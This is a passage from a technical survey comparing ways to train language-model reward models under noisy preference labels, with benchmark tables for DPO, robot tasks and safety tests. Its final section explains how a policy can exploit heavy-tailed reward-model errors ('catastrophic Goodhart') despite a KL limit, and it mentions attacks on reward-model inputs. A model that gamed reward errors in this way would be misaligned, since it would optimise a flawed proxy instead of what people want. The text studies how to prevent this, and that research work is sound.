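The flip mixture has the highest win rate in every column, although its lead over the unbiased correction on HH with 40% flips is negligible. The differences were larger with the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B. Its win rates on HH with 40% flips were 43.9% for the ordinary loss, 46.2% for smoothing, 52.1% for the correction and 58.2% for the flip mixture. The ordinary loss's win rate was below 50%, so choosing among 20 answers with that reward model was worse than accepting the default answer.

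Choosing the best of 20 answers uses only the order of the scores, so the test would not reveal score gaps that are too wide. The test also used uniform flips, which are exactly what the flip mixture assumes. But the mixture did best on UltraFeedback too, where the researchers added no flips. With Llama-3.1-8B, it won 72.5% of comparisons, against 68.9% for the ordinary loss, 66.5% for smoothing and 63.6% for the unbiased correction.

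Part of the difference between losses could come from update size. With ε = 0.4, the flip mixture's pull never exceeds 0.10, so training at an unchanged learning rate is much slower. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a version rescaled to a maximum pull of 1. It performed about as well as the original and was less sensitive to the choice of ε in DPO training.

The unbiased correction did much better in experiments by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, who proposed it. They trained GPT2-large to continue film reviews positively, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier supplied both the original labels and the final scores, and the methods were given the true flip rate. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.99 with the correction, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. When they trained a separate reward model and then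 a policy, the average was 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither.

These clean labels came from a single classifier, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. The labels on many similar comparisons therefore agree, which is when correcting an average should work best. The researchers did not test the flip mixture, although they give its likelihood in their paper.

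Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tried an approach that leaves the loss alone and removes suspicious comparisons. Two reward models train together, and in each batch each model passes the comparisons with the lowest loss to the other. The researchers also present easy comparisons before difficult ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level. The table gives the average accuracy over five test settings for reward models based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with random flips in three training datasets:

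| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Unbiased correction | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Two models filtering for each other | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

Smoothing and the unbiased correction help a little when 20% of labels are flipped, but not when 40% are. The two-model method is better throughout, even though it discards only 30% of comparisons when 40% are wrong. With 40% of labels flipped in Anthropic's data, accuracy on RewardBench was 64.4% with the ordinary loss, 67.6% when one model filtered its own training data, and 74.4% with two models.

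Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-filtering to confirmation bias, in which a model keeps the labels that agree with its mistakes. Redescending losses carry the same risk. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and it may not if both train on the same data.

The filter also removes comparisons that are close calls rather than mislabelled. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers sorted comparisons by how their losses changed during training. Reward models trained on pairs with unstable losses produced policies that won 25% of helpfulness tests and lost 47%. With reward models trained on pairs with steadily low losses, the policies won 41% and lost 22%. People found the responses in many of the unstable pairs difficult to tell apart, so removing these pairs may improve a policy without correcting any labels.

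*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) replaces the label with a probability, such as 0.7 for a weak preference, and measures the policy's log-probabilities relative to a reference model, or anchor. In controlled experiments across 12 noisy scenarios, this improved results over the paper's version of DPO by 12% to 93%, with the largest gain from 0.375 to 0.725 on a score called WinMass. However, the paper describes standard DPO as having no effective anchor, although DPO normally compares the policy with a reference model. Some of the gain could therefore come from a feature that ordinary DPO already has, and some from the extra information in graded probabilities.

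None of these experiments trained a language-model reward model with a Student-t link or a Huberised logistic loss. The R3M paper, whose method is equivalent to the Huberised loss, reports results for robots and DPO but no comparison with a robit model. The case for choosing one method over the other in reward modelling therefore still rests on theory and on tests in other fields.

### Robots, ratings and a misleading name

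One method in the robot experiments has a name that suggests a Student-t loss. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tested "t-CE" alongside other losses for noisy labels. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label, the ordinary cross-entropy loss has the series

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The t-CE loss keeps only the first t terms of the Taylor series for cross-entropy. This t is unrelated to Student's t-distribution. With t = 4, as in these tests, the loss cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. Its pull is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)⁴), which is 0.35 at a margin of −2 and 0.03 at −5, so it redescends, much like the partially Huberised loss.

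Keeping only the first term gives a loss of 1 − p, the mean absolute error between the label and the predicted probability. For ratings, absolute error gives every observation the same pull, but here the error cannot exceed 1 and the pull is p(1 − p), which falls to 0.007 at a margin of −5. The losses for a label and its opposite always add up to 1, so random flips do not change which model is best.

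RIME itself filters labels. It excludes those whose loss is above a moving threshold and reverses those to which the reward model gives a probability below 0.1%. It also trains the reward model before any labels arrive, to avoid filtering with a random model. The table gives results on four simulated robot tasks with 30% of labels reversed at random. Walker and Quadruped show the total reward per episode, and the other two columns show success rates:

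| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| Dropping the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

The two redescending losses beat the ordinary loss on all four tasks, and smoothing made little difference. But the smoothing setting corresponds to ε = 0.05, far below the true rate of 30%, while the method that drops the largest losses was set to drop up to 30%, exactly the true rate. Results also varied widely between runs (RIME's success rate on Hammer had a standard deviation of 42 points), so the ranking of methods with similar averages is uncertain.

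Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated one-legged robot, to teach it to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels and did much better than the ordinary loss. This error rate is about eight times the ε that Christiano and colleagues assumed, but it includes close calls and different ideas of a good backflip, because it measures disagreement with one expert formula.

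Pan and colleagues tested a filter for labels on single answers rather than comparisons. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the smallest total mismatch. One distribution contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same answers with the model's predictions. The mismatch between a recorded label and a prediction is larger if the answers differ in meaning or if the label and prediction disagree. The method matches only a set share of the data and leaves out the part with the largest mismatch. The filter therefore checks each label against predictions for similar answers as well as the prediction for its own answer.

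They turned ratings from three datasets into good-or-bad labels, reversed some of them in the training data, and trained a small network on a frozen language model's representations. The table gives the mean squared error on unmodified test labels:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
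| Best other method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Optimal transport | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Forward correction passes the model's predictions through a table of flip rates, as the flip mixture does when each class has its own rate. It helped only slightly here. The filter still outperformed ordinary training with language models of up to 72 billion parameters, but its lead over the best competing method is small.

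The improvement in reward models also carried over only partly to policies. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF rewards, its safety score on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, was 0.745 with the filtered reward model and 0.727 with the ordinary one. On FFT, another safety test, the scores were 0.268 and 0.217. Pan and colleagues note that their method relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar answers than wrong labels are, so a systematic mistake could pass the filter.

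### Heavy-tailed rewards

Rewards can also be heavy-tailed, with most of a policy's answers receiving ordinary scores and a few receiving enormous ones. This problem is separate from label errors because it affects the optimisation of a policy against a finished reward model, and it can arise even if every label was correct.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) limit on how far a policy may move can then fail. Suppose that the starting policy gives a share p of its answers a score above t, and a new policy raises that share to δ without changing the relative frequencies of the other answers. The divergence between the policies is

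δ·log(δ/p) + (1 − δ)·log((1 − δ)/(1 − p)).

If ordinary scores are near zero, the average score rises by at least about δt. The table gives the result for δ = 1%, with a tail like that of a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 and with an exponential tail:

| Share of scores above t | t | Minimum rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1,000 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.36 |
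| exp(−t) | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |

With the heavy tail, the average score rises a thousandfold while the divergence only slightly more than doubles. If the extreme scores come from mistakes in the reward model, the policy's answers may not improve at all. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

They propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has increased greatly. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio under the starting policy. It is 11.5 and 32 in the first two rows of the table, far above the KL values. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to a separate "gold" reward than a KL penalty did in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the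 reward model's input tokens.

Their guarantees cover tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Student-t tails are heavier than all of these. For ν = 3, an order-2 limit would still prevent the problem, because it forces δ to shrink in proportion to √p, or t^(−1.5), so δt falls as t grows. For a Cauchy tail, √p shrinks only like t^(−0.5), so δt can still grow without bound.

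A heavy-tailed error model can produce extreme rewards, because its link function stretches the score gaps for near-unanimous preferences. The flip mixture can also widen gaps, because it sets no limit on the score gap for pairs where agreement exceeds 1 − ε. Developers who use either method therefore have an extra reason to bound the scores before optimising a policy against them, even if the reward model ranks answers more accurately.
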